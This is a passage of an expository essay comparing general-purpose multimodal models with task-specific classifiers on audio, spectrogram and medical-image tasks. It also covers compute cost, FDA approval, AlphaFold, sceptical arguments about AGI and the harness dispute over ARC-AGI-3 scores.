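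This model had two advantages over the ones given pictures. It received the spectrogram's values in time order, and some of its starting weights came from a model trained on speech. Even so, its success suggests that a language model can use a spectrogram, and that the others failed mainly because they lacked suitable training.

### Heart, lung and cough sounds

*CaReCoS* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on spectrograms from seven collections of medical recordings. There seem to be no published tests of spectrogram pictures on models released in 2026. The strongest model in this study, GPT-5.1 from 2025, answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, but that average combines two very different scores.

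Half the questions were about facts recorded with each sound, such as the grade of a heart murmur or where on the chest the clinician had recorded it. GPT-5.1 got 13.0% of these right. It scored 84.6% on the other half, which were about clinical conclusions.

A model that misreads a murmur is unlikely to be drawing reliable conclusions from the murmur's spectrogram. It probably answered many of the second kind of question from medical knowledge, and Rajgarhia and colleagues found that it tended to give the most common textbook association. The grading was also lenient, because the language model that graded the responses accepted any with the same core meaning as the reference answer. Gemini 3 Flash had written both the questions and the reference answers, and no clinicians checked the conclusions. The researchers don't report testing the model without the spectrograms, which would show how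 much the images contributed.

The 13.0% isn't a pure measure of reading ability either, because the recorded facts include some, such as whether a patient smokes, that may not be visible in a spectrogram of a cough. Audio made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 42.0% from the recordings and 43.2% from the pictures.

### Naming sounds from recordings

Abdoli and colleagues tested models on 2,242 recordings of everyday sounds in 11 categories, such as doorbells and sirens, which they divided into 23 finer types. The prompt listed all 23 types and asked the model to reason freely and then choose one. The researchers scored each type with a measure called F1:

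$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For each type of sound, precision, $P$, is the share of recordings given that label that are of that type, and recall, $R$, is the share of recordings of that type that get the label. Suppose 100 recordings are of police sirens, and a model labels 80 recordings "police siren", 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. The overall score is the average F1 across all types.

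The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 85.6% on the broad categories and 56.7% on the finer types. Kimi-Audio, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 67.5% and 32.9%. SSLAM, a sound classifier with a fixed label set, did at least as well as Gemini on the broad categories, although it wasn't given the list of possible answers. It did worse on the finer types, partly because its labels don't distinguish between some of them, such as mechanical and digital doorbells.

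### Answering without the sound

A right answer doesn't show that a model used the sound. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio-language models (language models that also accept sound) on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without the sound. One question asks for the source of "the moo sound", so a model can answer "a cow" from the text alone. The table gives average accuracy.

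| Test | With the sound | Without the sound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% |

Foo and colleagues report that the models keep 60% to 72% of their score without the sound. This makes the problem look larger than it is, because random guessing alone would earn 36% of the MMAU score. Subtracting the score expected from guessing, both with and without sound, lowers the share kept to about 45% on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro.

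The sound matters more for some subjects than for others. Without it, average accuracy fell from 67.2% to 39.5% on MMAU's speech questions, but only from 44.5% to 41.6% on MMAU-Pro's questions about everyday sounds.

The language models inside these systems scored 37.4% on MMAU before any audio training, still well above chance. A developer could therefore raise a system's score by giving it a better language model, without improving its use of sound. Foo and colleagues recommend that developers report results with and without the sound, and that test writers check how many questions a model can answer from the text alone.

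They also cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece separately. Among questions that a model could answer only with sound, just 3.0% to 4.2% needed the whole recording, meaning that no single piece produced the right answer. But one lucky guess is enough for a question to count as answerable from a piece. A model guessing independently on five pieces, with four options each time, would be right at least once with a probability of

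$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$$

so the true share of questions that need the whole recording is probably higher.

### When the text contradicts the sound

Another test gives the model text that conflicts with the sound. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, paired real recordings of speech with transcripts in which one detail was wrong, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats". Each question had two possible answers, one matching the recording and one matching the transcript. The prompt included a warning that the transcript might be wrong and an instruction to answer from the recording. The 57,602 test items cover eight languages.

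| Model | Correct from sound alone | Followed the altered transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% |

Mishearing explains few of Gemini's errors, since it was nearly always right from the sound alone. It may explain more of Qwen2-Audio's. To check whether the models were simply bad at following the instruction, Billa replaced the recording with a speech recogniser's transcript, so that both sources were text. The share of answers that followed the altered transcript dropped to 1.6% for Gemini and 0.9% for GPT-4o. (This comparison left out recordings where the recogniser had got the important word wrong.)

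The results also depended on language. Gemini followed the altered transcript 8.1% of the time in English and 31.8% in Chinese. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Giving weight to text can be sensible for a model that often misinterprets sound. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested six vision-language models on conflicting pictures and text. The models shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. In Billa's test, the prompt specified which source to use, so following the transcript was an error.

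Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, examined whether a model that follows the text has failed to register the sound. In one of their examples, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds, a written description states that the sound is not constant, and the question asks whether it is. The researchers ran each model with the description and without it, and compared the log-probabilities $s$ of the two answers:

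$$M = s(\text{yes}) - s(\text{no})$$

A positive $M$ means the model favours "yes", the answer that fits the alarm. In 64.1% of the conflicts, across five open models and four tasks, $M$ was positive without the conflicting text and negative with it. In these cases, the model could get the answer from the sound, but adding the text reversed it. The models gave the answer that fits the sound 76.6% of the time without the text and 18.0% of the time with it.

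Gao and colleagues traced the reversal to a late stage of processing. They took cases that a model got right without the description and wrong with it. Copying the model's internal values at the last position of the prompt from the correct run into the incorrect one restored the right answer 81% of the time.

### Making models rely more on sound

The easiest repair is to change the prompt. Billa tried several wordings with Gemini on the English and Japanese questions, where the model had followed the altered transcript 19.0% of the time. This rate fell to 3.8% when Billa told the model that someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript, and to 7.9% when he told it to ignore the transcript completely. It rose to 33.0% when he asked the model to write down what it heard before answering. The first two wordings are useful only to a developer who knows in advance that the text is unreliable.

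Billa fine-tuned Ultravox in two ways on examples where the text and audio conflicted. Training only the part that connects the audio encoder to the language model raised the share of answers that followed the text rather than the audio from 49.4% to 75.9%. Training the language model instead lowered that share to 25.5%. In both versions, accuracy from sound alone fell from 80.1% to about 55%, on questions where guessing gives 50%.

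The repair from Gao and colleagues leaves the model's weights alone. It runs the model with and without the accompanying text and moves the scores from the first run, $s_J$, part of the way towards those from the second, $s_A$:

$$s = s_J + \alpha\,(s_A - s_J)$$

The amount $\alpha$ is zero when both runs give the same answer, and otherwise grows with the model's certainty in the run without the text, up to 1. Suppose the model gives "yes" for the alarm a probability of 0.2 with the description and 0.9 without it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined log-probabilities are −0.86 for "yes" and −1.26 for "no". This gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

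On three of the tasks, this raised accuracy on conflicting inputs to an average of 54.0%, compared with 65.3% for models fine-tuned on each task. When the text and the sound agreed, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 11 points, while the new method lowered it by only about two points across all four tasks. However, the method doubles the number of runs and can't help where the model misinterprets the sound. It reached only 20.5% on recognising emotions in a voice, which the models got right less than half the time even without misleading text. When the text and the sound conflict, the method also moves every answer towards the sound, even if the text is right.

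Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, changed the model's internal values instead. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each determine which tokens to draw information from. The researchers selected the 20 heads, out of 1,024, whose attention to the audio was most closely related to whether the answer was right. For each question, they ran the model on the recording and on silence, measured how the internal values differed in the layers containing those heads, and added a multiple of that difference to the model's values before it produced its answer. Accuracy on MMAU rose from 49.20% to 57.25% for Qwen2-Audio and from 64.50% to 69.40% for a related model, R1-AQA. Choosing heads at random raised accuracy by only about two points.

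These gains are hard to compare with other results. Foo and colleagues measured 63.9% on the same questions for what appears to be an unmodified Qwen2-Audio, which is higher than Glazer and colleagues' result after their repair. The way each team extracted answers may affect the results more than the repair does. Glazer and colleagues compared the model's scores for the four answer letters, while Foo and colleagues let the model write a response and then worked out which option it had chosen.

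### Refusals and confident mistakes

Unlike a photo classifier, a general-purpose model can describe the picture as a spectrogram and decline to interpret it. But models often answer when they should decline, and they sometimes turn down questions they could have answered.

Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer for 42% of the medical spectrograms from Rajgarhia and colleagues. It rarely refused when given the recordings instead, and its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 40.7%. Kimi-Audio gave no usable answer for 36 of the 2,242 everyday sounds, mostly because it repeated itself until it ran out of space. In one case it replied that there was no audio, although the researchers had supplied it. Fan and colleagues also found that Google's Gemma 4 12B often refused to transcribe noisy speech or reported that there was no speech.

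Models seldom express doubt when they answer wrongly. Abdoli and colleagues used a language model to classify the wording of 8,968 responses from four Gemini models. Depending on the model, between 92% and 100% of the wrong answers used confident language. The prompt required a choice, which may have discouraged hedging, but it allowed the models to express doubt in their reasoning. Longer responses were no more accurate than shorter ones.

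A general-purpose model's errors can be much harder to spot than a photo classifier's "goldfish" label. Rajgarhia and colleagues describe a wrong answer in which a model called a murmur "crescendo-decrescendo, grade II–III/VI", when its loudness was steady and its grade was II. Another answer described the sound of a diseased lung as a normal heart sound. Both answers use plausible medical terms, so a reader would need the right training or the original annotation to catch the errors.

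Automatic scoring can miss such errors too. A common measure of how closely two texts match in meaning gave some fluent but wrong answers more than 0.95 out of 1. It gave only 0.90 to responses stating that the spectrogram alone wasn't enough to answer the question.

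## Why task-specific models are still built

Engineers might keep building task-specific models because they are more accurate than general-purpose models, or because they are cheaper, faster and easier to check. Once general-purpose models are as accurate on a task, engineers can be expected to stop building task-specific models for it, unless cost and ease of checking also matter. For naming objects in photographs, task-specific classifiers are moderately more accurate and much cheaper.

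### Naming objects in photographs

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models with classifiers trained on ImageNet. Because many ImageNet photographs have a wrong label or show objects from several categories, annotators relabelled the 31,250 test photographs for 625 of the 1,000 categories, leaving out most of the wild animals that only experts can tell apart. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of a photograph's new labels.

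| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version tested | Takes its labels as text | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | Vision-language model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | Vision-language model | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Vision-language model | 62.0% | 70.6% |

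The corrections reduced EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. The scoring accepts any answer for the 4.3% of photographs that fit none of the labels, and excluding those photographs, the lead is about 8 points. Classifiers trained on ImageNet gained little from the corrections, probably because they had learned the quirks of its labels. On 1,894 photographs whose single correct label differed from the original, GPT-4o was right 38.3% of the time and EVA-02 26.8%.

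Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, instead of GPT-5 because of technical problems with OpenAI's service. The gap may be smaller for current models.

Some earlier conclusions about vision-language models depended on how researchers matched free text to labels. Kisel and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Yuhui Zhang, Alyssa Unell and others searched each answer for a label's exact name. Under that rule, "jumbo jet" would be wrong if the label were "airliner". The study found that models always did worse when answering freely than when choosing from a list. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to compute features for the answer and every label, then picked the label whose features were closest to the answer's.

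With this matching, LLaVA-OneVision did much better when answering freely (62.0%) than when choosing from a list of all 1,000 labels (43.4%). It often gave answers that were not on the list, and matching those to the closest label raised its score with the list to 52.7%. Qwen3-VL also did better without the list, but GPT-4o did worse (70.9% without it, 75.4% with it).

Multiple-choice tests can distort the comparison even more. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were chosen at random and 90.7% when they were labels that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 labels to choose from, it scored 74.7%.

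GPT-4o can name something that isn't on the list of labels, which a fixed-label classifier can't do. It did so for 5.3% of all photographs and 16.4% of those that fit no label, though it still chose a listed name for most of the latter.

### Medical images

In medical research, a "specialist" is often a vision-language model trained mainly on medical images and text. It covers a narrower subject than a chat assistant but can still do more than one task. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, tested 18 general-purpose and specialist models on 12 datasets that include X-rays, tissue slides, skin photographs and eye scans.

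The researchers also adapted models to individual datasets. For diagnosis, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its image features. For question answering, they trained the projector and a small set of added weights in the language model. The table gives the general-purpose models' average lead over the specialists, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the specialists led.

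| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side adapted | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| Only the general-purpose model adapted | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Both adapted, on kinds of image unfamiliar to the specialist | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) |

The middle row favours the general-purpose models because only they trained on examples of the task. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, adaptation raised their average AUROC from 0.504, which is about chance, to 0.845, close to the best specialist model's score. The adaptation changed few weights, but CheXpert supplied 223,414 training X-rays. A hospital with a few hundred X-rays might see much less improvement.

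A frozen encoder with a new linear classifier has one task and a fixed label set, so it is a task-specific model. The diagnosis results therefore show that broad training is a good starting point for building such models.

Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, tested a task that needs more precision, called segmentation, in which a model marks every pixel that belongs to a structure. They compared networks trained for one kind of image with Google's Gemini, which received a written request and drew the outline with its image generator. The score was the Dice coefficient:

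$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of pixels the model marked and $B$ is the set an expert marked. If each marked 100 pixels and 80 were the same, the score is 80%. The researchers ran each specialist on its whole test set, then gave Gemini the 5% of images where the specialist scored highest and the 5% where it scored lowest.

| Structure | Images | Specialist | Gemini |
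|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the bowel | Specialist's best | 97.4% | 87.7% |
| Polyps in the bowel | Specialist's worst | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| Breast tumours | Specialist's best | 95.2% | 70.5% |
| Breast tumours | Specialist's worst | 3.1% | 21.1% |
| Blood vessels in the retina | Specialist's best | 91.5% | 62.4% |
| Blood vessels in the retina | Specialist's worst | 58.7% | 28.3% |

Gemini's better results on polyps and tumours are weak evidence that it is more robust on hard cases, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret them. The images were chosen because the specialist had failed on them, so almost any other model would look better, and Gemini's scores were still too low to be useful. The retina result is more informative because the specialist won even on its own worst images. Retinal vessels are thin, faint lines, and Gemini found the main ones but missed much of the detail. It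 also marked some fine vessels that the experts had left out, which became visible when the researchers increased the contrast.

In these comparisons, narrow models clearly did better at precise work and at tasks with plenty of labelled examples. Their advantage was smaller, and sometimes reversed, when examples were scarce or the images were unfamiliar.

### Arithmetic for one image

The models differ much more in the computation they need than in accuracy. The estimates below count each multiplication and each addition as one operation and ignore minor steps such as softmax.

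ResNet-50's first layer applies 64 filters of 147 weights each at 112 × 112 positions, which takes 118 million multiplications and about as many additions. All the layers together take 4.09 billion multiplications per photograph, or about 8.2 billion operations including additions.

For the vision-language model, the estimate uses the design of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the general-purpose models that Zhong and colleagues tested. Its image encoder takes a picture of 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. A short question might add 54 tokens and the answer 10, for a total of 640. The language model has about 7 billion weights and uses each one once per token, for one multiplication and one addition:

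$$2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 640 \approx 9.0 \times 10^{12}$$

The image encoder and projector add about 0.4 trillion operations, and the steps in which tokens exchange information add about 0.2 trillion. The total is about 9.6 trillion, roughly 1,200 times as many as ResNet-50 uses. A chip that sustained 100 trillion operations per second would process a million photographs in 82 seconds with ResNet-50 and in about 27 hours with the vision-language model.

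The ratio depends on the assumptions. Representing the picture with 256 tokens, as Google's Gemma 3 does, would halve the language model's share. Listing 1,000 labels in the prompt, at three tokens each, would make the total about six times larger, although software can store and reuse the results if the list never changes.

ResNet-50 also needs less computation than more accurate classifiers such as EVA-02. EVA-02 applies about 300 million weights to 1,024 squares of a larger picture, which takes about 0.7 trillion operations. This is nearly 90 times as many as ResNet-50 needs, but only one-thirteenth as many as the vision-language model.

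Memory matters too, especially in a phone or a camera. At two bytes per weight, ResNet-50 takes up about 51 megabytes and a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Sharing one encoder between images and sound saves little memory, because nearly all the weights are in the language model.

Building a narrow model costs money, because someone has to collect labelled examples and train it. If it costs $F$ to build and saves $s$ per image compared with a general-purpose model, it pays for itself after $F/s$ images. With invented figures of $20,000 and a tenth of a cent, that is 20 million images. A factory camera that checks ten items a second would reach that number in about 23 days, but a museum with 5,000 photographs to sort would do better with a general-purpose model.

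### Testing and approval

A fixed input, task and label set make a model easier to test because the test can closely resemble the use. To check a pneumonia detector, an engineer runs it on X-rays with known diagnoses and counts the mistakes. If it catches 950 of 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches is

$$0.95 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.936 \text{ to } 0.964$$

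An engineer can test two versions of a task-specific X-ray model on the same X-rays and compare their error rates. A chat assistant that accepts X-rays is harder to test because users can ask any question in any wording, and its answer may change from one attempt to the next. Someone has to judge whether each answer is right, and a low error rate on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

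The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It warned that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The range of possible inputs and outputs is so large that testing a representative sample may be impractical. The paper suggests assessing such devices somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors. A device would have to pass benchmark tests and a clinical evaluation of whether it performs as intended before it reached patients. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

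The great majority of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised so far are built for bounded tasks. Its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them (76%). The makers of 1,553 devices (96%) used the 510(k) route, which requires evidence that a device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The maker of a detector for one condition can often cite an earlier detector for the same condition, but an assistant that answers any medical question has no obvious predecessor.

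Mesko also states that no device on the list uses generative AI or a large language model. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, found no language models among 1,016 earlier authorisations. But more than 100 of those devices used AI to generate data, so whether Mesko's claim about generative AI holds depends on how the term is defined.

A device that does only one task can be built on a more general model. In September 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* reported that the FDA had cleared software that finds and locates suspected abnormalities in chest X-rays. DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many uses. Restricting such a model to one task lets its maker test it like any other detector.

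A device that is easier to test hasn't necessarily been tested thoroughly. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Just three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The pneumonia detectors that did worse at new hospitals also had fixed inputs and labels, but a test at the original hospital would have missed the drop in performance.

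### AlphaFold and what a count of narrow systems measures

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how valuable a system can be even if it does only one task. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

AlphaFold first searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures, then returns coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score for each amino acid.

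In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method, as John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). DeepMind and a partner institute have since released more than 200 million predicted structures. Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

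AlphaFold is nonetheless as limited to one kind of input as an image classifier is. Biologists write each amino acid as a letter, and every letter in "THE CAT SAT" stands for one. Given those nine letters, AlphaFold would predict a protein shape, probably with low confidence.

AlphaFold's success is evidence about protein structures and the value of a well-chosen task, not about what a chat assistant can do. The number of narrow systems in use doesn't by itself measure that either. The FDA's list could look much the same whether general-purpose models read X-rays badly or read them well but cost far more to run and had no agreed test. Radiology may dominate the list partly because it already had digital images and common file standards, as radiologist Pouyan Golshani suggests in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). The list also counts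 authorisations, which may be a poor guide to how often doctors use the devices. Measuring what general-purpose models can do requires running them on the same cases as the narrow ones.

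## What narrow systems imply about near-term AI capability

When an image classifier calls thunder a goldfish, it is tempting to conclude that AI is a long way from general ability. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI systems fail on inputs unlike their training data.
2. Such failures show that a system has skill without general understanding.
3. Current methods can produce only systems of this kind.
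4. So AI with general ability is not near.

The audio example supports the first step for classifiers with fixed labels. Pneumonia detectors at new hospitals and KataGo's lost games support it for other systems. Performance tends to drop as inputs get stranger, but the size of the drop varies a lot, and not every system fails. The pneumonia detectors kept much of their accuracy, and GPT-4o did far better than chance on spectrograms of everyday sounds.

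The goldfish label is poor evidence that the classifier lacks understanding, because none of the available labels was correct. A person who heard thunder and had to reply with one of 1,000 object names would also give a wrong one. KataGo's losses are better evidence, because it had a good move available that a novice can learn to find.

The claim about current methods is where the audio example gives no support at all. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and its builders trained it for one task. How much an observation $E$ should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one view than under the other:

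$$\frac{P(\text{near} \mid E)}{P(\text{far} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{near})}{P(E \mid \text{far})} \times \frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})}$$

ResNet-50 always returns a label, so it will name an object when given a recording of thunder whether general AI is near or far away. This result has probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and observing it doesn't change the odds that general AI is near.

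Even if current methods could never produce general AI, someone might soon find a method that can. Any conclusion about when general AI will arrive also depends on what counts as general ability, and people who disagree about the date often define it differently.

### Stronger sceptical arguments

In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that it is a fallacy to think narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that each narrow success is a step towards general intelligence. She repeats a comparison that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited to his brother, that by this reasoning the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. In her account, common sense has been the unexpected obstacle to progress from narrow to general intelligence.

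Mitchell's argument removes one reason to expect general AI soon, but it doesn't show that general AI is far away. It also weakens the case for treating the classifier's "goldfish" label for audio as evidence that general AI is far away. If narrow systems aren't early versions of general ones, neither their successes nor their failures are good evidence of how much progress is still needed.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with and how much practice it got. Much simplified, his measure is the average over tasks of

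$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two programs with almost no built-in knowledge learn a card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after two million. By this measure, the first scores 100,000 times higher. A developer can therefore use training data to make a system as skilled as they like without making it intelligent, so a long list of things a model can do is weak evidence of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

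Two other sceptics criticise the methods themselves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks extrapolate poorly beyond their training examples and need to be combined with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* that he disputed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with general ability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the French magazine Alliancy the same month that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he had proposed an alternative system that learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of its actions, and plans accordingly.

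Even if LeCun is right about language models, general AI could still arrive soon through the approach he prefers. His position and Marcus's are more useful as predictions about what language models will keep getting wrong. Some recent tests are relevant to those predictions.

### Training on many tasks and combining narrow systems

The sceptics' claim that current methods yield only single-task systems is false if taken literally, because methods similar to those used for image classifiers already produce models that do many tasks. Without retraining, GPT-4o named photographed objects, matched spectrograms to sounds and answered questions about recorded speech, though it did some of these badly.

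In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that general ability doesn't have to be in one model. In his account, developers could automate more and more tasks with separate AI services, including the task of developing new services, and together these services would be general.

A collection of narrow AI services could learn to name a new kind of sound using the tools that retrain image networks. One service would detect that no existing classifier fits the recordings. Others would collect labelled examples, fine-tune a network on their spectrograms and test the result. Each service would do only its own job, but the one that selects what to build next would need broad judgement, and a sceptic could fairly say that this just moves the hard part of general intelligence into that service. The process also depends on every service working correctly. If five services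 each do their part correctly 95% of the time, independently, the whole chain works $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time.

Sceptics reply that wider coverage is not the same as better generalisation. Few kinds of input are new to a model trained on most of the internet, so it can look adaptable while mainly relying on similar training examples. That may be why newer image models cope with blurred and noisy photographs.

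This is a good objection to evidence from public tests, but it doesn't show that such models can't generalise. GPT-4o got much better at naming sounds from spectrograms when its prompt included labelled examples. It had probably seen spectrograms in training, but it was still using examples it had just been given. For many practical purposes, whether a model generalises or relies on tasks covered in training matters less than it seems, since a model that can do every task in an office is useful there however it learned them. It matters much more in research, where the tasks keep changing.

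### Four claims about generality

Arguments about narrow and general AI often run together four properties that a system can have separately.

| Property | How to test it | A system that has it and may lack the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Count the modalities it accepts | A router in front of a photo classifier and a sound classifier |
| Range of tasks | Give it different instructions without retraining it | A chat model that accepts only text |
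| Reliability on unfamiliar cases | Compare its accuracy on familiar and new sources | A pneumonia detector that works equally well at every hospital |
| Speed of learning new tasks | Count the examples or attempts it needs | A program that learns new board games in a few tries and does nothing else |

The goldfish label shows that the classifier can handle only a limited range of inputs. Adding an audio encoder can remove that limit without improving anything else. Mitchell's fallacy is about the step from doing one task well to doing many. Marcus worries mostly about how systems handle unfamiliar cases, and Chollet about how quickly they learn.

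*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a definition of artificial general intelligence that rates performance and generality separately. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, respectively), and "superhuman". It rates AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as general but only emerging. It includes learning new skills among the abilities a general system needs. It doesn't specify which tasks to test, so two people could rate the same model differently.

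*A Definition of AGI*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas of ability taken from research on human intelligence. Two of the areas are hearing and vision, so a text-only model could score at most 80%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. The total score can hide such a gap, because a system could reach 90% with no lasting memory and would then have to relearn its job every day.

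*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them. It finds the opposite fault in Chollet's approach, which risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over memory

The most direct test of how quickly AI systems learn new tasks is ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, an organisation Chollet co-founded. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win. People without special training can solve every game. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

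ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score by September was either 62.7% or 99.9%, both from the same model, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the written notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations to fit the model's context window.

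| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up before Astra came out. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and long conversations were shortened.

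The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* disagrees, pointing out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which many outlets had published, including The Next Web itself. Sol earned its score in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

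The corrected comparison still shows a very large improvement under identical conditions, so the harness can't explain most of the progress since March. The adapter lets the model keep its own earlier thinking, as every human player could, but doesn't supply the rules of the games. The 62.7% score is the right one for ranking models, while the 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize now reports both, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

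The result challenges sceptics who expected learning efficiency to remain out of reach for AI. ARC Prize itself had predicted that AI would need many more actions than people. For its human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra, using the adapter with maximum effort, needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes recorded the objects and rules of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand. LeCun's 2022 proposal called for world models that a system can use for planning, and Astra built something like them for these small game worlds.

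However, the test doesn't measure everything in Chollet's definition. Counting actions measures a player's experience with the new game but not the player's prior knowledge and experience, and Astra had already had an enormous amount of training. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize describes Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it is AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

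### How long a task a model can complete

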